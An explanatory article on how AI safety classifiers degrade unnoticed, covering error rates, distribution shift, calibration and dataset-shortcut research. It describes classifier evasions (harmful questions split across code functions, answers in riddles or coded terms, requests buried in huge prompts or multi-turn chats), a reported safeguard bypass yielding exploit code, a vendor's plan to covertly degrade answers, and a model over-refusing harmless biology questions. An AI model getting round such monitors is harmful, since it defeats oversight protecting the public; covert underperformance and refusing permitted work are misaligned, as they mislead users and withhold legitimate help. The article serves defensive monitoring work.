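# How deployed AI safety classifiers lose accuracy without warning, and how the loss can be detected

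## What is a safety classifier, and what does it mean for one to degrade?

A safety classifier is a model that scores the inputs or outputs of an AI system or online service for harm, so that the system can block, flag or log the harmful ones. Engineers also call it a guardrail or a guard model. For example, a company may run every message to its chatbot through a classifier and refuse to answer those that score high. Developers also train chatbots to refuse harmful requests without a classifier, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training methods are not robust enough to be the only safeguard.

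A classifier degrades when it flags a smaller share of harmful items than it did when its operator tested it, or wrongly flags a larger share of harmless ones. This can happen even if nobody changes the classifier, because its error rates also depend on the traffic it receives, which changes over time.

### Where classifiers sit

An input classifier scores the user's request before the main model responds. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open input classifier, lists the actions an operator can take based on that score: block the request, route it elsewhere, log it, escalate it or send it for more review. An output classifier scores the model's answer, often while the model is still generating it, so that the system can cut it off partway.

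Attackers can evade both input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes attackers who got past an input classifier by splitting a harmful question across several functions in a block of code, then having the main model reassemble the question. Others got past the output classifier by having the model answer in riddles or call chemical reagents "food flavorings". To address this, the team used an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that prompted it. Human testers trying to break the classifiers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, though two discoveries are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

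A classifier can also take as input the main model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added classifiers of this type with GPT-5.6. They can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it, according to OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview.

Finally, a classifier can search the logs after the fact. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get around a model's safeguards. These can outperform real-time classifiers because no user is waiting, so the operator can use more computation on each item. But by the time they detect a jailbreak, the user may already have the answer.

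### The main kinds in use in 2026

The smallest classifiers are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a language model that turns text into a list of numbers and doesn't generate text. The developer trains it further on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it then returns a probability that a new item is harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses an encoder called DeBERTa-v3-base as its main test subject. Newer encoders handle several tasks in one pass. *GLiGuard* (2026) includes descriptions of the tasks and labels in the input, so a single run covers the safety of the prompt and the response, the category of harm and the jailbreak strategy.

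Guard models start from a full language model. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the first Llama Guard by fine-tuning its Llama-2-7B model to judge prompts and responses against a written list of risks. Google's ShieldGemma models range from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Bielik Guard* (2026), which introduces classifiers for Polish, also describes Qwen3Guard, which supports 119 languages and labels items as safe, controversial or unsafe. Operators decide whether to block "controversial" items, so two services running the same model can have quite different error rates.

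A third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to classify text. Kramár and colleagues append the text to a fixed detection prompt, and the model outputs a decision directly, with no intermediate score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a related approach, in which a model is fine-tuned to take a written policy and a piece of content and reason about whether the content violates the policy. A conventional classifier never receives the policy and learns only from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything.

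Then there are activation probes, the cheapest of the lot. In its simplest form a probe multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights, adds the results up and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are the learned numbers, and σ is the squashing function. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. However, the probe depends on one particular model, because its weights fit only that model's activations.

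Operators often chain a cheap classifier to an expensive one. In Anthropic's version, a probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the final score is a weighted mix of the two classifiers' scores. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to select content for a reasoning model to review. This saves a great deal of money, but harmful content that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the second cannot make up for the first one's degradation.

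### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most of these classifiers give each item a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also inconveniences more innocent users.

Striking that balance requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues, who worked on requests for help with cyberattacks, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on a validation set. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on innocent questions about security 2. For their exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This second method controls how often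 ordinary users are refused but not the share of attacks caught, which has to be measured separately.

Write y = 1 for a harmful item and y = 0 for a harmless one. Three quantities then describe a classifier at work:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, P(flag | y = 1).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, P(flag | y = 0).
- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, P(y = 1).

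Consider an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. A day's traffic looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

About five out of six flags are false alarms, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in 200. Harmful requests are so rare that even this small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. The numbers in the table are round, and real ones vary with how narrow the classifier's target is. Anthropic's cascade, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, about a twelfth of the share in the table.

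If recall falls to 80%, the classifier flags 800 of the harmful requests and misses 200, four times as many as before, while the row for harmless requests stays the same. Plain accuracy, the share of all requests that the classifier gets right, falls only from 99.50% to 99.48%. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. The overall percentage is nearly worthless when harm is rare, so for a safety classifier, a loss of accuracy has to mean worse recall or a worse false positive rate.

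Two further measures describe the scores themselves. One is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but can mislead when used to judge a deployed one. If a change in the traffic lowers every score by 0.1, the ranking of items and the AUC stay the same. But harmful items that used to score just above the threshold now score just below it, so recall drops.

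Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of the items that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.9, about 90% really are harmful. (Engineers also speak of "calibrating" a threshold, as with the 0.1% refusal rate above. That is a different matter, and a classifier with a carefully chosen threshold can have badly calibrated scores.)

### Three ways for the data to shift

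A distribution shift is a change between the data on which a classifier was built or tested and the data it now receives. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found researchers using half a dozen names for it and proposed a common definition: the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y differs between training and use. That joint distribution factors in two ways,

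P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

and the standard kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right label for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, users might start to write in slang that was rare in the training data, but a threat in that slang is still a threat. *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that covariate shift can hurt any classifier except the best possible one, which in practice means all of them, because training fits a model well only where it had plenty of examples. Suppose the invented service's classifier still catches 95% of harmful requests in familiar language but only 50% in the new slang. Once a third of harmful requests are in slang, overall recall is 80%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses a separate term, sub-population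 shift, for cases where the groups in the traffic stay the same and only their proportions change.

In a prior probability shift, the prevalence P(y) changes but the typical content of each class, P(x | y), does not. For example, abuse might surge after a news event, with three times as many harmful requests of the same kind as before. Recall and the false positive rate hold steady, because each is a rate within one class. The service still catches 95% of harmful requests, but it now misses 150 a day instead of 50. The scores also lose their calibration. Items that score 0.5 used to be harmful half the time and are now harmful about three times in four. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes a table showing that when prevalence changes and P(x | y) does not, P(x) changes and so does P(y | x), the probability that a given item is harmful.

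Concept shift is a change in the right label for the same input, P(y | x). In safety, the obvious example is a revised policy. Suppose the service prohibits a type of request that it used to allow, that 188 such requests arrive each day, and that the classifier flags none of them. Recall is now 950 out of 1,188, or 80%. The requests and scores are the same as they would have been the day before, and only the definition of harm has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider this the hardest of the standard kinds of shift, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* reports no known method designed to counter it when estimating how common each class is. A policy-reading model like OpenAI's has an advantage here because the operator can give it the new policy the same day, while a conventional classifier needs new labels and retraining.

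These cases can occur together in live traffic. A new group of users may bring both new vocabulary and a different rate of abuse, and attackers reword harmful requests because the old wording stopped working. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that shift is common in adversarial settings. They describe the case where P(x) and P(y | x) change together as currently "impossible to solve".

### A changed classifier and changed traffic

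Recall can also fall because someone changes the classifier itself, by retraining it, moving its threshold, or updating the main model that a probe reads. These faults can be serious, but they start at a specific time, and there is usually a record of the change. A simple way to look for them is to rerun the classifier on a stored set of labelled examples. If it used to catch 95% of the harmful ones and now catches 80%, something in the system has changed.

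The same check can't detect a loss of accuracy when the classifier is unchanged but the traffic has changed, because the stored examples come from the old traffic. The classifier will catch 95% of them both today and next year, even if its recall on live requests has fallen. After a policy revision, the stored labels are out of date too. Leong says deployed classifiers rely on a stationarity assumption, which is that future inputs will resemble those the operator used to calibrate the classifier. This holds only loosely even for harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on Anthropic's production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. An operator can find a gap like that by counting refusals, but finding a gap in recall requires labels, because the missed requests are the ones the classifier passed as harmless.

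## Why does no error appear when accuracy falls?

When a safety classifier starts to miss more harmful requests, the numbers its operator can see without labels barely move. The count of flags is a good example. Write π for prevalence, r for recall and q for the false positive rate. The flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, is then

flag rate = πr + (1 − π)q

On the invented service, this comes to 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.5945%, or 5,945 flags a day. If recall falls to 80%, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same.

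| Per day | Recall 95% | Recall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Total flags | 5,945 | 5,795 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16.0% | 13.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.50% | 99.48% |

The number of flags drops by only 2.5%, because most flags are false alarms, and the number of false alarms stays the same. Even if the classifier caught no harmful requests, it would still produce 4,995 flags a day, only 16% fewer than normal.

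A 2.5% drop in the number of flags could pass for chance variation on any one day. Even if traffic were perfectly steady and flags arrived independently, the daily count would vary with a standard deviation of about √5,945, or 77. A drop of 150 is roughly two standard deviations, and chance alone produces a drop at least that large about one day in 40. Over a few weeks, the chance variation would average out and the drop would be clear.

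But real traffic isn't steady. If the service receives 975,000 requests on a Saturday instead of a million, the lower volume alone reduces the number of flags by 149. The operator can correct for volume by watching the flag rate instead of the count, but the mix of requests changes too. If the harmless requests one week are slightly easier to classify, so that the false positive rate is 0.485% instead of 0.5%, the flag rate falls to 0.5795%, the same rate the loss of recall would have produced. A 16% fall in the number of harmful requests has the same effect, so the operator cannot infer recall from the flag rate alone. Variation of this size is ordinary. Leong found that a statistical test for changes in classifier scores raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic, unless he recalibrated it on representative traffic.

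A slight drop in flags is also reassuring, because an operator will probably conclude that there is less abuse or that the classifier is flagging fewer innocent people.

### A wrong answer delivered on time

Engineers usually monitor a running service through latency (how long each reply takes), error codes and uptime (the share of time that the service responds). Suppose someone asks for help making a weapon, and the classifier wrongly returns a harm score of 0.03 after 40 milliseconds. The server attaches the code for success, the main model answers, and the log records a normal request. A correct score of 0.03 for a cake recipe would leave the same record. To tell the two apart, the monitoring software would need its own way to detect harmful requests, which is the classifier's job.

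Service monitoring catches crashes, timeouts and overloaded servers, but it can miss even a classifier that returns nothing if the surrounding software supplies a result anyway. Leong describes monitors built on reasoning models that ran out of tokens before giving an answer. The software treated the empty reply as a default score, so the failure looked like a normal result.

### Who complains

People can report errors that software doesn't detect, but they mostly report harmless requests that the classifier blocked. Someone whose harmful request got through has the answer they wanted and good reason to keep quiet. If one in 100 wrongly blocked users of the invented service complains, the operator receives about 50 complaints a day, and this number stays the same when recall falls to 80%.

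Human review tends to have the same bias, because reviewers mostly look at what the classifier flagged. The misses are among the 994,205 requests a day that it passed, and even after the fall in recall, only about one in 5,000 of those is harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 passed requests every day would find one miss every five days on average, compared with one every 20 days before recall fell.

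Complaints about over-blocking arrive quickly, as they did after the launch of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that passed suspect requests to a less capable model, a switch it calls a fallback. Anthropic warned in its launch post that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon.

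The next day, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model on June 10, but Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article came out. On June 12, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

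Outsiders could also measure false positives, because harmless test questions are easy to find. An unsigned web page, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives results for 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public set of academic questions. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120. This was a small, informal test of one configuration on one occasion, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the blocks arrived as error messages, so false positives appeared in the error logs, although harmful requests that the classifier missed would not have.

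A government order, discussed below, took the model offline from June 12 to July 1, and complaints resumed when it returned. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected posts from users who couldn't get answers about mitochondria or cancer research. One of them received a notice stating that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now".

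Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier on August 7, two months after launch. Its staff had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail, and had consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 fell by about 85%, though Fable 5 still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

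Anthropic chose the broad setting knowingly and said so in advance, so this was not silent degradation. But the case shows how uneven the evidence is. Anthropic gave a number for the reduction in fallbacks, while on recall it wrote only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It may well have measured recall before the release, but users will not tell the company if recall later turns out to be lower than it thought.

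This steadily pushes the operator toward flagging fewer requests. Suppose the invented service responds to complaints by raising its classifier's threshold, which cuts the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.4% and recall from 95% to 80%. Complaints fall by a fifth, and daily flags fall from 5,945 to 4,796, so reviewers have less to do. Everything the operator can see has improved, but the classifier misses 150 more harmful requests a day.

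Even wrongly blocked users complain only if they know what happened. Anthropic originally planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when they seemed to be developing frontier language models. According to Understanding AI, critics learned of this from page 13 of the system card, the document describing the model's testing and safeguards. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported accusations of "secret sabotage". The company replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to the weaker model. If it had kept the restriction hidden and undocumented, false positives would have produced almost as few complaints as misses.

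### Confident far from the training data

One might expect a classifier to hesitate over inputs unlike anything in its training data. If it did, its average confidence would fall as traffic changed, and the operator would have a warning without any labels. A simple logistic model shows why this often doesn't happen. Let x be the number of alarming words in a request minus the number of everyday ones, and let

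score = σ(wx + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose harmful training requests cluster around x = 2 and harmless ones around x = −2, and training produces w = 2 and b = 0. A typical harmful request then scores σ(4) = 0.982, and a typical harmless one scores σ(−4) = 0.018. Someone then writes a harmful request entirely in cooking terms, so that x = −6. Although the training data contained nothing like it, this request scores σ(−12), about 0.000006, so the model classifies it as safe with far more confidence than it does a typical harmless request.

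The classifier can be nearly certain about an input x far from its training examples because wx + b is a straight line that keeps falling beyond the data, and σ turns any large negative number into near-certainty. The score depends on how far x is from the boundary between the classes, not on how far it is from the training examples.

Training does not correct this, because the usual loss function penalises wrong or uncertain scores only on the training examples. Training can also make the model overconfident, because a larger w always reduces the loss when the boundary separates those examples perfectly. With w = 4, for example, the typical harmful request scores 0.9997 instead of 0.982.

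Guard models are far more complicated, but their last step is much the same. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) explains that these models produce a number for each possible label, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and convert the numbers into probabilities. With two labels, this amounts to applying σ to the difference between the numbers.

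In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that training a guard model on the label alone lets it rely on any shortcut that separates the training examples. They revealed test prompts to several guard models a little at a time. The models' confidence often jumped from low to near-certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even where the phrase was misleading.

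### How well calibrated are guard models?

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of items in bin m and N is the total number of items. Confidence means confidence in the predicted label, so an item with a harm score of 0.02 counts as a "safe" prediction with 98% confidence. If a model is 95% confident on average about the items in a bin and classifies 80% of them correctly, the bin's gap is 15 points.

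Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on user prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on model responses, at 11.4%. WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions on one large test set with at least 90% confidence. ECE also varied greatly between benchmarks. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another, which consisted of harmful requests. If it was as confident on those requests as elsewhere, it must have classified about two-thirds of them as safe.

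Good classification doesn't guarantee good calibration. On prompts written to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and the share of flags that are correct) of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the 34.9% alone isn't evidence of overconfidence. When given a single blank space to classify, WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5%. A blank message is harmless, but near-certainty without any evidence suggests that the model favors "safe" by default.

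The standard fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw output scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. It reduced the first Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts only from 28.5% to 26.3%. Temperature scaling can lower the classifier's confidence, but it can't change which label is more probable, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier misses the same requests as before.

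Newer models are better calibrated, though different test sets make the figures hard to compare. Lek and colleagues built a guard model that asks which label better explains the text, instead of predicting the label directly. Its average ECE was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a 35–40% reduction in ECE for Llama Guard models after training them for semantic robustness. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard trained only on labels, so this kind of training doesn't always produce bad calibration. The reasoning guard in the same comparison put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no range for adjusting the threshold.

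Good calibration on a test set may not last when the traffic changes. Leong cites an experiment in which a small drift in a classifier's internal representations destroyed its accuracy while its confidence stayed high. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests separate models that predict whether a guardrail's decision is right. On unfamiliar datasets, the best of these had an expected calibration error of 20.6%, although the models were still good at ranking decisions by reliability.

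Confidence does sometimes fall on unfamiliar inputs. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold that let a guard model decide at least 80% of development examples itself and pass the rest to a human or a stronger model. Without special calibration training, the model met that threshold on only 34% to 42% of examples from three new benchmarks. An operator would notice if the share of requests needing review tripled. A drop in confidence is therefore a useful warning, but operators can't assume that accuracy is steady just because confidence is.

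### When the loss is visible

A rise in false positives is much easier to notice than a fall in recall. If the invented service's false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, it produces 999 more flags a day, an increase of 17%, and gives 999 more people a reason to complain. Outside testers may also notice. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* mentions that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge. A fall in recall is easier to see in the flag rate where harm is common, because correct flags make up more of the total.

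Companies tend to learn of their classifiers' misses from outsiders. Some misses are discovered only after a victim, a journalist or the police trace harm back to the system. Researchers find others by looking for them. Amazon researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the model's launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company then suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

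Anthropic considers the bypass minor because every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The bypass also seems to have worked from the start, rather than because the classifier lost accuracy over time. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic also set up a programme for security researchers to submit bypasses, and began assembling a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These reports can show that a gap exists, but not how many harmful requests have already passed through it. An operator needs past traffic to investigate that, and Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 partly so that it can study bypasses later.

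## How much accuracy is lost on kinds of input the classifier has not seen?

Developers usually take a classifier's test examples from the same collections as its training examples, so the test results can look excellent even if the classifier does much worse on input from other sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this difference for classifiers that detect attacks on language models, using 18 public datasets that contain 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text such as an email to hijack the model that processes it. The harmless ones include office emails and ordinary questions to chatbots.

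### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin's main classifier was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. He first tested it by five-fold cross-validation, the standard method. He shuffled all the prompts, split them into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Prompts from every dataset therefore appeared in both the training and the test data.

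He then used a stricter method called leave-one-dataset-out:

1. Set one dataset aside, such as LLMail, a collection of attacks written as emails.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Score the prompts in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for every dataset, pool the scores and compute the AUC.

The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. A random malicious prompt scored lower than a random harmless one in about 1 of 250 pairs in cross-validation, and in about 1 of 11 when the test dataset was left out of training. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models and reports gaps from 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B) to 16.5 points (Qwen-3.5-2B).

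Six of the datasets have official test sets, so he could also compare the probe's accuracy on each test set with and without that dataset in its training data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
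| deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little, but four of the gaps are larger than 16 points.

It is hard to predict which unfamiliar data a classifier will do poorly on. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, without having trained on any of them. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B, trained in the same way, caught none. The Llama probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but 90.8% of AdvBench, a similar set.

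The probe's AUC was still 0.912, but it did much worse at a strict threshold. When Fomin set it to wrongly flag 0.4% of harmless prompts, close to the invented service's 0.5%, it caught 46% of plain harmful requests from unseen datasets, about 20% of jailbreaks and email-style injections, and 12% of password-extraction attempts. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so no single threshold suited them all.

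### Learning the source instead of the harm

Fomin's explanation starts with how researchers build these datasets. Of the 17 datasets he left out in turn (after merging two similar ones), six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label all the prompts in these 11 datasets correctly by recognising where they came from. For example, if every office email in the training data is harmless, the classifier can predict "harmless" from the email format alone. This shortcut works equally well in cross-validation, because the test emails come from the same archive, but fails when someone writes an attack as an office email.

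The reverse may have happened with the Enron emails. When Fomin left them out of the training data, many of the remaining emails were attacks, and the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails, compared with 0.8% when they were included.

The sources are certainly easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. To find out how far the attack classifier relied on such cues, he used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. He then computed how much of each feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing from training:

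r_j = min over i of ( w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets )

A feature with r close to 1 is useful whichever dataset Fomin leaves out. A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 without one particular dataset has an r of 0.03, so nearly all its value came from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if r was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%.

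Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. When he removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, its AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Datasets with only one kind of prompt can't fully explain the gap either, since five datasets that contain both kinds had an average gap of 12.5 points.

He also tried seven standard remedies, and none of them helped much:

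- Training the probe against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.4 points, with unstable results from run to run.
- Giving small datasets more weight, in two versions, lowered it by 1.0 and 0.5 points.
- Balancing the types of attack lowered it by 0.8 points.
- Balancing malicious and harmless examples left it about the same.
- Setting the shortcut features to zero, which he tried on Gemma, raised it by 0.7 points.
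- Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points.

The last result is the most informative, because deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. This makes sense for a dataset like InjecAgent, where instructions arrive inside a tool's output, which both distinguishes the dataset and is part of what makes the instructions attacks. Deleting the directions that identify the dataset lowered accuracy on InjecAgent by 34 points but raised it on LLMail by 21.

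Better tests reveal this loss. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, puts all paraphrases of an example in either the training data or the test data, and has separate test sets for new subjects and new formats. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also tests detectors on three collections from outside their training data.

### Public benchmarks and newly written prompts

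An operator who downloads a finished guard model can't retrain it with a dataset left out, and often doesn't know what it was trained on, but can test it on newly written prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he wrote for the study. He compared the two sets for nine of the models, and all nine were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

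These figures are for plain accuracy, though, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, against 93% of the new ones. A model that passes nearly everything will get most of the harmless public prompts right, and its accuracy will appear to fall sharply on the new set, which has few harmless prompts. Young also reports each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so approximate recall can be calculated for each set. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

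| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Implied recall, public | Implied recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's loss is real and very large. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, because it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Granite's small gap is less impressive than it looks, since it misclassified about half of the harmful prompts in both. (In 11% of its responses, it carried out the user's request instead of classifying it.)

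Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts during training, a problem called contamination, but says he can't prove it. The new prompts are also harder. The public ones often ask openly for something harmful, such as a script that hijacks someone's computer. Many of the new ones hide the purpose behind a professional pretext. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into a company's database. The average error rate across all the models on prompts with a business pretext was 96.8%.

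Young wrote the prompts himself and concedes that he may have favoured styles he expected to work. Some are also ambiguous enough that a reasonable moderator might let them through. Separating contamination from difficulty would require new prompts written in the same blunt style as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard also caught 90% of those, contamination would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. Without such a test, the difference in difficulty seems enough to explain much of the gap, and contamination could explain some of the rest.

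### Long prompts and long conversations

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini shows cause and effect more clearly, because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on mostly short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by inserting harmful requests into large amounts of computer code. They also tested them on conversations that started innocently and became malicious over several turns.

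| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
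| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages a score over every token. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +3 each, so its average is +3. If an attacker puts it in the middle of 900,000 tokens of code that score −1 each, the average for the whole prompt is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that matter, but the other tokens are so numerous that they still determine most of the score.

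Using the highest token score instead of the average makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each token of harmless code had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger the probe, a 900,000-token prompt would trigger it 59% of the time. One of the team's probes of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

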